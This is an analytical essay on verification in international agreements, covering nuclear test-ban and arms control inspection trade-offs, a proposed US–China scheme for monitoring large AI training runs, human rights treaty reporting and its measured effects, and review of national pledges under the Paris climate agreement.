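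Research on the test ban did narrow the range of answers. In 1958 a conference of Western and Soviet-bloc experts concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. New American data then suggested, wrongly as it later turned out, that the experts had understated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. Meanwhile the physicist Albert Latter calculated, at the request of the weapons scientist Edward Teller, that exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity would muffle the signal. The effect was real, but a cheat would have needed suitable rock, a huge hole and a way to hide the work. Supporters of the ban stressed these difficulties, while opponents stressed that cheating was still possible.

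Officials with the same evidence still disagreed about the remaining risk of a nuclear test ban. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect verification system because it would discourage cheating, while conservative Republican senators wanted an ironclad one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, thought the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one. A government's judgment depends largely on whether it compares a treaty with perfect inspection, which makes any treaty look unsafe, or with a world in which every country tests, which may make even an imperfectly verified ban look safer.

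People who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also use a demand for certainty against it. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its nuclear superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments". No number of inspections could have met that objection. The Chiefs accepted the limited treaty once the White House had met their conditions, some of which concerned further testing. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article by van der Vink and Paine on later talks, holds that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw. In their view adequate verification was feasible, and the real obstacle was that several administrations did not want to confront the testing question itself.

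Motives are hard to prove, and supporters of arms control exaggerate too. SIPRI's 1985 study *Verification* complains of both enthusiasts who boast that satellites can read car licence plates from 200 kilometres up and "professional fear-mongers" with bizarre schemes for evading detection. A fair test is to ask objectors what level of checking would be enough. Herter had an answer, but someone who treats every conceivable evasion as disqualifying does not, and in effect opposes any agreement, intentionally or not.

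### Does inspection follow danger?

If governments matched verification to risk alone, the most dangerous weapons would have the strictest inspections. Wan and colleagues, at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, looked for this pattern in their scores for 31 arms control agreements. The scores reflect how many inspection mechanisms an agreement has, how much access inspectors get, whether inspections are automatic, how independent inspectors are of the parties, what the agreement says about national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access counted most.

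Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more, on average, than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, scored 36, above the average for the high-risk group. The Biological Weapons Convention scored about half that. Wan and colleagues conclude that the politics of each negotiation explains the exceptions better than the danger of the weapon does. They note that the highest scores went to US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties, in which each side had the same reasons and the same ability to demand checks. This symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the fourth-highest score, 49, and its inspections took place in only one country.

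The scores came from a two-day research event in April 2026 and are best read as a rough sorting. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, scored only 17, although it gives observers access to every part of the continent at any time. A larger problem is that the data cover only agreements, not failed negotiations such as the 1963 talks on a complete test ban, so they may miss the cases where governments disagreed most bitterly over inspection.

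### What access gives away

Two rivals could often reach the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their arms, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspections show a rival more than whether a state is complying. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

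In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. The watching state can offer its rival a favourable settlement of their disputes, or it can take some costly action such as going to war or building up its own forces. Under a deal, the first state stays unarmed in return for better offers. It will resist the temptation to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the attempt. S is the total value a deal creates for the two sides by sparing them an arms race or a war. W is what the cheat can expect once it has armed, and V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before then. The cost of arming is k, and δ is a discount for waiting one round. The left side is the most the cheat could lose, multiplied by the chance that the other side finds out, and the right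 side is what the cheat gains by trying. Together they set a minimum for τ, which is higher when arming is quick or would greatly change the balance of power.

Satellites and spies sometimes provide that minimum by themselves. If they don't, the state has to admit inspectors, who may learn where its bases are vulnerable, how weak its other forces are or how to help its domestic enemies. With enough access, the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal, and it can't convincingly promise not to. No deal is therefore possible when detecting cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely give. In the model, if openness gave nothing away, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was.

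An example much simpler than the model itself shows how the floor and ceiling work. Let t be the share of relevant sites that inspectors can enter, and suppose that the chance of detecting a violation is also t. The inspected state loses 10t in security from this access and gains 6 from the agreement, so it would accept a t of at most 0.6. If deterring cheating requires a detection chance of 0.75, the state would lose 7.5 and so refuses. Now suppose that better-designed inspections reveal less, so that the state loses only 6t. At t = 0.75 it would lose 4.5 and come out ahead by 1.5. A harsher response to cheating could also make the deal acceptable. If it lowered the required detection chance to 0.5, the state would lose only 5 even under the original inspections.

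In the early 1980s, during negotiations for the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants working on stealth technology and radar. They then designed the narrower inspections that the treaty used, at one production site and with a deliberately coarse sensor. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet strength. The Soviet Union's estimate of the harm from inspection fell partly because these leaders, rather than the generals, were now making it.

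Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, almost always at presidential palaces or Special Security Office sites. The office was responsible for concealing weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams, and in captured recordings, Iraqi officials worry that inspections could endanger the regime. The United States mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

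Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspection, because shipyards could hardly hide them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and the Admiralty feared that they would discover how low Britain's stocks were. One minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing that Britain could protect it from Germany.

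In each of these cases, archival records show that officials worried about what inspectors would learn. This is good evidence that the trade-off mattered, but it is harder to show that it decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, but that depends on whether weapons were Washington's main reason for wanting Saddam gone. They also note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how large the cases are, but the trade-off may not have caused all of the spending.

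Coe and Vaynman disagree with those who, like Gallagher, put domestic politics first. They think domestic politics obstructs arms control only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe, so each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks. The 1963 talks fit both accounts. Khrushchev's memoirs describe the fear that Coe and Vaynman's model predicts. But while inspections that revealed nothing except tests would have removed his objection, the Joint Chiefs would still have objected because they wanted to go on testing.

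### Telling military from civilian use

The technology partly determines how much inspectors need to see and how much else they will learn. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, distinguish two properties, which Daley applies to AI. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and access reveals more when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 kinds of arms technology by these properties and compared the results with the history of attempts to limit each one.

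| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses across forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships: agreements that relied on intelligence instead of inspectors |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology: hardly any agreements |

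The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, is the exception in the bottom right-hand corner. Nuclear fuel is perhaps the most informative case. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only an inspector inside can tell which it is doing. But a visit to the plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and governments have tolerated such visits.

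A technology's position in the table can change. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, and talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 after the United States asked for inspections of both. By the 1970s missiles stood in silos while larger rockets carried spacecraft from well-known launch sites, and the two countries limited missiles without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites. Both changes happened in the same few years, so it is hard to separate their effects. In space technology, by contrast, military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as one, because a craft that can repair a satellite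 can also wreck it.

The researchers who proposed the theory also did the sorting, which is a matter of judgement. They expect AI to end up in the bottom right-hand corner. Daley is a little more hopeful about the large computer clusters that developers use to train advanced models. These are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power and cooling. But the same cluster may serve university research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

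### A training declaration between Washington and Beijing

To see what monitoring would involve, Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must give advance notice of any training run above a compute threshold on covered chips and allow it to be monitored. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and could ask for managed access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other is building without capping either side's AI.

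Daley argues that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse with AI. A government that fears spying restricts the records it hands over, and the gaps leave doubt about whether it is complying. Officials and politicians whose approval the agreement needs then cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. Better AI can speed up this cycle. Software that can detect an undeclared training run from power and chip data can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. A cautious government also has to consider what future systems might extract from records it hands over today.

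The simplified example shows how a better monitor might prevent an agreement. Suppose new software raises detection from t to 1.25t, where t is the share of sites inspectors can access, so they need access to only 0.6 of the sites instead of 0.75. If the software also raises the security cost from 6t to 11t, the total cost rises from 4.5 to 6.6. The agreement is still worth only 6 to the inspected state, so the state rejects it.

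Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing the checks so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else, and letting the inspected side audit what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Cryptographic checks on chips might do part of this. He would also have independent teams test the proposed ways of cheating, using scenarios that both sides accept beforehand, and publish how uncertain the results are. That would make it harder to raise a new technical objection each time agreement came close. Joint testing could begin before there is a treaty, as it did for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although that work took two decades and AI would need much shorter cycles. Monitors would also have to catch a forbidden training run before anyone could copy the finished model.

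Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle without ending it, and concedes that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a hostile state. The cycle is plausible, but no AI agreement has yet tested it. The INF talks are a reason to doubt that it is inevitable, because the redesigned inspections calmed the fear of spying and the demand for access anywhere at any time went away. Missiles changed slowly, however, while an AI threshold can go out of date while an agreement is still in force, as developers learn to get more from the same computation or improve a model by giving it more computing power when it runs.

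The scheme also assumes that both governments want warning more than they want surprise. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a bargain before it makes sense to work on the espionage problem, and that they do not seem to be open to one today. Daley accepts that a country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have no reason to join. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such a country would still make a deal if inspection revealed no secrets, because its rival could offer concessions worth as much as the advantage the country gave up. But it is hard to think what Washington or Beijing could offer the other in exchange for lasting dominance.

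## Reporting without inspection: human rights treaties

Arms treaties need inspectors largely because one side's cheating endangers the other. A government that tortures prisoners in its own jails breaks the UN Convention against Torture of 1984, but it does not endanger the other parties. A country can respond to a rival's forbidden missiles by building its own, but it gains nothing by torturing its own citizens in response to a neighbour's use of torture. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) points out that governments therefore have little incentive to police one another's breaches.

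In the inequality used earlier, a government complies when the chance of detection is high enough, given what it would lose if caught. With human rights, that loss is missing. Even if a monitor detected every case of torture, a government that wanted to frighten its opponents could carry on as long as nobody responded. But an honest government also loses little when others cheat. Danish prisoners benefit from a ban on torture whether or not other countries observe it. Governments therefore have little reason to fear that an unverified treaty will constrain only the honest, and they have signed human rights treaties with almost no inspection.

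### Following one report

Each of the nine main UN human rights treaties has a committee to monitor it, known as a treaty body. *New Proposals for Human Rights Treaty Body Reform* gives their size as 10 to 23 experts. The parties to each treaty elect these experts, who serve as individuals and not as delegates of their governments.

A government that joins the 2006 Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities must report to the treaty's committee of experts within two years, and at least every four years after that. Its officials describe the country's laws and spending, and give figures such as how many disabled children attend ordinary schools. Disability groups send the committee rival accounts, often called shadow reports, which may show that the schools have no ramps or that the law has no budget. The committee compares these accounts and sends the government written questions,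 called a "list of issues". The government replies in writing, then sends a delegation to Geneva, where the experts question it in public, usually for about six hours over two days.

The committee then publishes "concluding observations", which set out its concerns and recommendations but do not legally bind the government. Many treaty bodies ask for an early account of what the government has done about a few urgent recommendations. The next full report should cover the rest.

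Countries are at different stages of this process. Northeastern University School of Law's *Human Rights Bodies' Hearings & Sessions* (2026) lists the disability committee's plans for August 2026. The committee was to examine reports from five countries, including Chile and Qatar, and send questions to five others that had already reported. Gabon and San Marino were to receive questions before reporting, a shortcut in which their answers serve as the report. Guinea had sent no report, so the committee planned to question it without one.

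The experts never enter a school or hospital to check what the government has written. They depend on outsiders for that, and may have little besides the official account if the government has shut the country's independent organisations.

### Review by other governments

A treaty body can examine only states that have joined its treaty, but the Universal Periodic Review, which the UN Human Rights Council has run since 2008, covers all 193 UN members. Other governments review each state every four to five years, using the state's own report, a summary of submissions from civil society groups and a compilation of UN findings. According to UPR Info (2026), an organisation that follows the process, this compilation includes the treaty bodies' conclusions.

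The state's delegation makes a presentation, takes questions and hears recommendations from other countries' diplomats. The state later says which recommendations it accepts, and the Council adopts the outcome at a full session. Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) records 13 such adoptions in June and July 2026, including those for Australia, Rwanda and Nauru. Diplomats have less freedom than the treaty bodies' experts because they also have to protect alliances and trade, and a friendly government can use its speaking time for praise. But a recommendation from an ally may be harder to dismiss than one from a committee.

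### Treaties that allow visits

Most human rights agreements rely on reports, as does the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. A few human rights agreements also allow inspection. Under the 2002 Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, a UN subcommittee may visit any place of detention in a member country and speak to prisoners in private. A state consents to all such visits when it joins, and must also set up its own body to inspect prisons. The subcommittee keeps its findings confidential unless the government agrees to publish them or refuses to cooperate. The Council of Europe's torture-prevention committee makes similar visits in Europe. The committee that oversees the Convention against Torture can also investigate signs of systematic torture, but needs the government's permission to enter the country.

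Prisons hold few military secrets, so these visits should largely avoid the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Yet about half of UN members have not joined the protocol. Governments evidently have other reasons to keep inspectors out, including embarrassment and a wish to go on mistreating prisoners.

### Enforcement at home

If other states have little reason to enforce a human rights treaty, pressure to comply has to come from elsewhere. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), by political scientist Beth Simmons, argues that it comes mainly from inside the country. A treaty can put a subject the legislature would otherwise have ignored on its agenda. It also gives lawyers a text to cite in court and lets campaigners demand that the government keep its public promise. Simmons returned to the book in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*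 (2012).

Before Japan ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1985, it changed its nationality law so that Japanese mothers married to foreigners could pass on their nationality, as fathers already could. It also passed a law on equal opportunity at work. Under that law, employers at first mostly had only to try to treat women equally, but the rules became stricter in 1997. Japanese women's groups already wanted reform, but the planned ratification gave the government a deadline. A study that compared Japan just before and just after ratification would miss this effect, because the first reforms came before ratification.

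In Simmons's account, people use a treaty when success would be worth a lot to them and they have a reasonable chance of it. Some invented numbers show what follows:

| Type of country | Value of success | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Country moving towards democracy | 6 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| Stable dictatorship | 9 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Citizens of a stable democracy already have most of the rights in a human rights treaty. People living under a dictatorship would gain a great deal from those rights but may go to prison for demanding them. The treaty should therefore matter most in countries between these extremes.

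Simmons and another political scientist, Cosette Creamer, then asked whether the reporting itself also has an effect. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2019) describes four ways it might. Officials who repeatedly defend their record before a committee may come to accept its standards. Ministries that have to supply figures find out which data they lack and may start collecting them. Civil society groups organise to write shadow reports and publicise the results. As a committee applies a treaty to one country after another, it builds up interpretations that lawyers and judges can use.

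In the early 1980s, the negotiators of the torture convention disagreed about how much power to give its committee. Some states favored wide powers because, in words quoted by Creamer and Simmons (2019) in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, "self-policing by states has not been entirely successful". Other states resisted this.

Reputation may also influence governments, since some want to look respectable to voters, donors or allies. But Hathaway argues that ratification can relieve the pressure for difficult reforms, because a government improves its reputation as soon as it ratifies and, if monitoring is weak, may never be penalized for breaking its promise. This is a version of the arms controllers' worry about false confidence, except that the people harmed are the government's own citizens.

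### Hathaway's test

Hathaway tested whether human rights treaties improve behaviour, using data on 166 countries over nearly forty years. The data covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of men in the legislature. In a simple comparison, countries that had ratified a treaty usually had better ratings than those that had not. But richer and more democratic countries might do better with or without a treaty, so Hathaway's statistical model accounted for wealth, democracy, wars, population and the previous year's rating. It then estimated whether countries' records, at different lengths of time after ratification, differed from what these factors would predict.

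After these adjustments, the advantage disappeared. Of ten tests of worldwide treaties, eight found no statistically significant relationship, and two linked ratification to worse practice. Both of those results depended on the choice of model. The genocide result held only when the model allowed for fixed differences between countries, and the torture result only when it did not. Of 11 tests of regional treaties, five linked ratification to worse practice. Two linked it to better practice, but not under other versions of the model. The European torture-prevention convention, which provides for prison visits, showed no significant effect on torture, although Hathaway could compare its members only with other countries in the Council of Europe.

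Most of these results show only the direction of an effect, because a step from 2 to 3 on a torture scale has no natural unit. The effect on the share of men in a legislature is easier to interpret because it is measured in percentage points. In the model, full democracies that had ratified the Convention on the Political Rights of Women had a share about 0.04 percentage points lower for each year since ratification. Ten years after ratification, the share would be about 0.4 points lower than the previous year's share and the other factors would predict. The effect can accumulate, since each year's share influences the next, but it is small in any one year.

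Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied government repression from 1976 to 1999 in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005) and found a similar gap between promises and conduct. Governments often ratified treaties for show, and sometimes became more repressive afterwards. But countries whose citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations tended to have better records. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui take this as a sign that campaigners can use even empty promises to put pressure on governments. Lower repression could also explain the ties, since a government that lets its citizens join such organisations is probably less repressive to begin with.

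### When the monitors become stricter

Both studies depend on ratings that researchers derive largely from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that these monitors have changed how they find and interpret information about abuse. If they now look harder and count more acts as violations, a country's human rights practices can improve without its rating improving.

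Suppose a country has 1,000 cases of torture a year, and monitors record a fifth of them, or 200. The country ratifies the torture convention, and twenty years later it has 600 cases, but monitors now record half of them, or 300. Recorded torture has risen by 50 per cent even though actual torture has fallen by 40 per cent. Hathaway's model allowed for a steady trend over time, which would correct for some of this error, but not all of it if monitoring standards rose unevenly.

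Fariss estimates the change in standards by treating a country's real respect for human rights as a hidden quantity, θ. In simplified form, the chance that a report places the country in a worse category is

F(αₜ − βθ),

where F turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term αₜ stands for how strict the monitors are in year t, and β for how closely their ratings follow real conditions. When αₜ rises, a country whose conduct has not changed gets worse ratings. Fariss lets αₜ vary from year to year for the annual reports, but holds it fixed for records of mass killings, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. If the annual reports become harsher while the records of killings improve, the model attributes much of the difference to stricter monitors.

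Using the corrected data, Fariss (2017) found in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* that countries that had ratified UN human rights treaties respected human rights more, not less. The relationship remained when Fariss changed the measures and the model.

The correction depends on mass killings being a fair guide to other abuses. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov questioned this, and also whether standards had changed at all. If governments killed fewer people in massacres but tortured just as many prisoners, the continuing torture would appear in the model as stricter monitoring. *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (Fariss 2019) defends the original conclusion. Either way, the older finding that treaties are associated with more abuse is much less secure than it looked in 2002.

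### Who joins

Better data do not remove selection bias, which arises because states choose whether to join a treaty. Suppose ten countries have the same amount of torture, and five of them have already decided to reduce it by 30 per cent. If only those five sign a treaty, it will appear to have caused the entire reduction when they are compared with the other five, although it caused none of it. Fariss's positive result could come from this bias or from a real effect.

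Hathaway's figures on who ratified show how strong this selection can be. They compare the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights with its Optional Protocol, which lets individuals complain to the treaty body about their own government. The countries below all scored at least 6 out of 10 for democracy:

| Civil liberties rating (1 is best) | Ratified the Covenant | Accepted complaints |
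|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 53% |
| 3 | 62% | 47% |
| 5 | 40% | 11% |
| 6 | 29% | 6% |

Countries with poor civil liberties were less likely to ratify the Covenant, and very few of them joined the Protocol, which lets citizens file complaints. The Protocol's members would therefore have had better civil liberties records than other countries even if the complaints procedure had achieved nothing.

Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. In *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (2007), Hathaway argues that a democracy with a poor record hesitates to join because its courts and voters may enforce the treaty. A dictatorship with an equally poor record faces less risk of this and may sign readily. If enough such dictatorships join, the treaty's members will include many of the worst abusers.

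Researchers can try to correct for this with an "instrument", something that makes a country more likely to ratify but does not otherwise affect its conduct. Hathaway could not find one in 2002. Simmons used several, including how many neighbouring countries had ratified and how difficult a country's ratification procedure was. These help, but neighbours may all ratify because democracy is spreading through the region, and democracy could reduce abuse even without the treaty.

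### Where effects appear

Simmons's statistical results and case studies mostly fit the pattern in the invented numbers above. Ratifying the torture convention was associated with less torture mainly in countries that were moving towards democracy or had some experience of it. Simmons found little change in stable dictatorships, and little in stable democracies, where there was less to improve. For ratification to make a difference, courts also had to be independent enough to rule against the government.

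Hathaway's results fit Simmons's theory less well. Full democracies that ratified did better than expected on genocide, on women in the legislature and, if they had accepted individual complaints, on civil liberties. They did worse than expected on torture. Most of the improvements disappeared when Hathaway included less complete democracies, where Simmons's theory predicts larger effects. This may be partly because countries with middling democracy scores include some that have not changed for decades as well as some that are changing quickly. Neither study gives much reason to expect that a treaty alone will restrain a secure dictatorship.

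The evidence on reporting is more encouraging. Creamer and Simmons collected states' reports to the Committee Against Torture and found that the reporting process affected how widespread torture was. They attribute this to information reaching people at home, including civil groups, journalists and legislators. *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a University of Pennsylvania summary of another of their studies, describes similar improvements in policy towards women.

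These studies also face a selection problem, because a government that has decided to reform may be more willing to report. In earlier work, Creamer and Simmons found that democracies, especially new ones, wrote better reports. Simmons would also expect a treaty to have the most effect in new democracies, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the reporting and how much from the change of government.

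### Delays, cuts and empty chairs

If reporting works through repetition, long gaps between reviews should weaken it. At the end of June 2025, 316 state reports and 1,530 individual complaints were awaiting review, according to a United Nations document. The UN then cancelled the treaty bodies' third session of the year because it was short of cash. The backlog would be larger if every government reported on time, so it understates the treaty bodies' lack of capacity.

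The cuts deepened in 2026. ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026), a Geneva non-governmental organisation's account of what the committees' chairs told the General Assembly, reports that the committees lost about 40 per cent of the year's planned meeting time. They postponed 51 reviews of states and more than 100 decisions on complaints. Clearing the backlog of reports would now take almost four years, compared with two in 2023. A country could go 14 years between reviews, by which time most of the officials who prepared its last report will have left their posts. The chairs had earlier discussed a fixed eight-year review calendar, according to a 2024 United Nations status report.

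The General Assembly amended a longstanding rule on 30 June 2026 to ease the cash shortage, but Human Rights Watch warned in *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) that severe funding problems remained. The disability committee has begun testing a faster procedure for first reports from the poorest countries, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026).

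The Universal Periodic Review has had a different problem, which is that some states have not attended their own reviews. In November 2025 the United States became the second country to miss its review, after Israel, according to Al Jazeera's *United States skips UN review of its human rights record*. Israel had missed its turn in January 2013 but took part that October. The Council considered a decision calling on the United States to resume cooperation, and moved its review to 10 November 2026. The United States stayed away again, which Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) called unprecedented in the review's nearly 20 years. The review is now due in January, according to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026).

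ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN* (2026) reported that a State Department spokesperson wrote "we give no credibility to the agency" and accused the Council of failing to condemn the worst violators. Under the Council's practice, a government can stop its own review by not attending. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies have asked the UN's human rights chief to present an update on the United States early in 2027. That would not need US cooperation, just as the disability committee did not need a report from Guinea before asking it questions.

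## National pledges under review: the climate agreements

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a cut in emissions anywhere reduces warming everywhere. A government therefore gains when its neighbours burn less coal, which is not the case when they stop torturing prisoners. Each country wants the others to cut their emissions and is tempted to leave the cost to them.

Suppose ten equal countries can each make an emissions cut that costs 40. Each cut prevents damage worth 10 in each of the ten countries, including the one that makes it.

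| Countries making the cut | Net gain for one that cuts | Net gain for one that does not |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 60 | – |
| Nine | 50 | 90 |
| One | −30 | 10 |
| None | – | 0 |

All ten countries do better if everyone cuts than if nobody does, but each gains 30 by dropping out, whatever the others do. Dropping out is fairly easy to notice but harder to punish. If the other nine abandoned their own cuts in response, the free rider would lose 90, but each of the nine would fall from 50 to zero. A country that cuts alone loses 30, so the arms controllers' worry that a limit binds only the honest applies to climate, though it hardly applies to human rights. In practice, some cuts pay for themselves through cleaner air or cheaper power, and governments have reason to make those cuts without an agreement.

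### From Kyoto to Paris

Governments first tried to negotiate one another's targets. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, an addition to the UN climate convention of 1992 (the UNFCCC), 37 countries accepted legally binding emissions cuts averaging 5 per cent over a five-year period. Harstad (2023), in *International Climate Action*, calls these negotiations "top-down". As a penalty, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 per cent.

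The penalty did not apply to countries that stayed out or left. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and China and India had no targets. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they rose, and in December 2011 it announced its withdrawal. The countries that remained all met their targets, some by buying credits abroad, but global emissions kept rising. Much of eastern Europe had met its targets before the talks began, because its heavy industry had collapsed along with communism.

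At Copenhagen in 2009, governments invited each country to name its own target, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 made this the permanent system. A country that chooses its own target can limit its losses if others do little, which helps explain why nearly every government joined. It can also promise no more than it already planned to do.

### Canada's pledge under review

Each party to the Paris Agreement decides what it will do and submits this as a "nationally determined contribution". Canada, which joined the agreement after leaving the Kyoto Protocol, first pledged to cut its emissions to 30 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. In 2021 it raised the target to between 40 and 45 per cent below.

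Every two years, a party files a biennial transparency report containing an inventory of its emissions by gas and source and the figures it uses to track its pledge. The UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for the second round, although the least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose. Canada posted its new inventory in April 2026. By late May, nearly 40 parties had posted theirs, almost all of them industrialised.

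A team of technical experts reviews each country's report against common rules. The team can "recommend" a change where a rule is mandatory and "encourage" one where it is not. Canada's reviewers noticed that its first report gave no figures for precursor gases, pollutants such as carbon monoxide that affect the climate through chemical reactions in the air. Canada replied that it already reported them to another UN body, and the reviewers encouraged it to include them in future. Of the 29 reviews in the first half of 2025, 25 took place in the country under review, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Technical reviews advance climate transparency, reporting capacity*. Visiting reviewers go through the data with officials, but they have no right to enter a power station or an oilfield.

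Other governments then put questions to the country, first in writing and later at a public session. The June 2026 session covered 37 parties, including China and Canada, according to a UNFCCC summary. Czechia asked what had happened to the stricter rules on methane from oil and gas that Canada had proposed in December 2023. In its written answer, Canada (2026) repeated what it had told the European Union, that it had finalised the regulations. Such exchanges put a government's position on record, where campaigners at home can use it. But few governments ask questions. Nine parties received 111 written questions before the November 2025 session, all from seven rich delegations (UNFCCC, 2025).

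At a 2018 session held under an older version of this procedure, nine delegations questioned Canada about its policies. A UNFCCC summary of the session noted that Canada "may face challenges" in meeting its 2020 target. Canada missed the target and faced no penalty.

Every five years, the parties assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake". The first ended in Dubai in December 2023 with a finding that the world was off track and a call to move away from fossil fuels in energy systems. The stocktake did not rate individual countries. Governments were then meant to consider the result when setting their pledges for 2035. Canada promised to cut emissions by 45 to 50 per cent from the 2005 level, a range that begins where its range for 2030 ends. Under the Agreement, each pledge is expected to go beyond the last, but the country decides by how much.

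### What Paris requires

The binding duties are mostly procedural. A party must submit a pledge every five years, take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and report on emissions and progress. It has no legal duty to meet the target, so if Canada tries to meet its 2030 pledge and fails, it will still have complied.

The rules also bar technical review teams from making political judgements or assessing whether a pledge or a country's domestic policies are adequate. A team can tell Canada that its inventory omits a gas, but not that 45 per cent is too little. Independent research groups publish ratings of adequacy, but these have no official standing.

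A committee of experts follows up when governments fail to submit required documents. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) reports that it opened 208 cases in 2025, mostly over missing new pledges or first transparency reports. The committee writes letters, extends deadlines and offers help, and it describes itself as "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive". Another 75 pledges arrived between October 2025 and March 2026. The committee presents this as a result of its work, but many governments were also preparing pledges for the November 2025 UN climate summit. By July 2026, 149 parties had submitted new pledges and 45 had not.

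Even complete pledges are hard to compare. One country promises a cut in total emissions, another a cut per unit of economic output, and a third a cut against its own forecast. In the third case, a government can make its promise easier to keep by forecasting higher emissions. Agreed guidance on the features of a pledge would help, but *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that governments failed to agree on any at their November 2026 summit in Antalya. The summit's main political text also collapsed, and according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), it had lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels.

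### Checking emissions without inspectors

The Paris Agreement has no compulsory inspections, but outsiders can still check a government's figures for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Burning a tonne of carbon always produces about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a tonne of coal that is 70 per cent carbon produces about 2.6 tonnes. Anyone who knows how much fuel a country mined, imported, exported and stored can estimate its emissions, and can check the imports and exports against other countries' trade records.

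Domestic fuel statistics are harder to check from outside. In 2015 China revised its figures based on its own economic census and disclosed that in some years it had burned up to 17 per cent more coal than it had reported.

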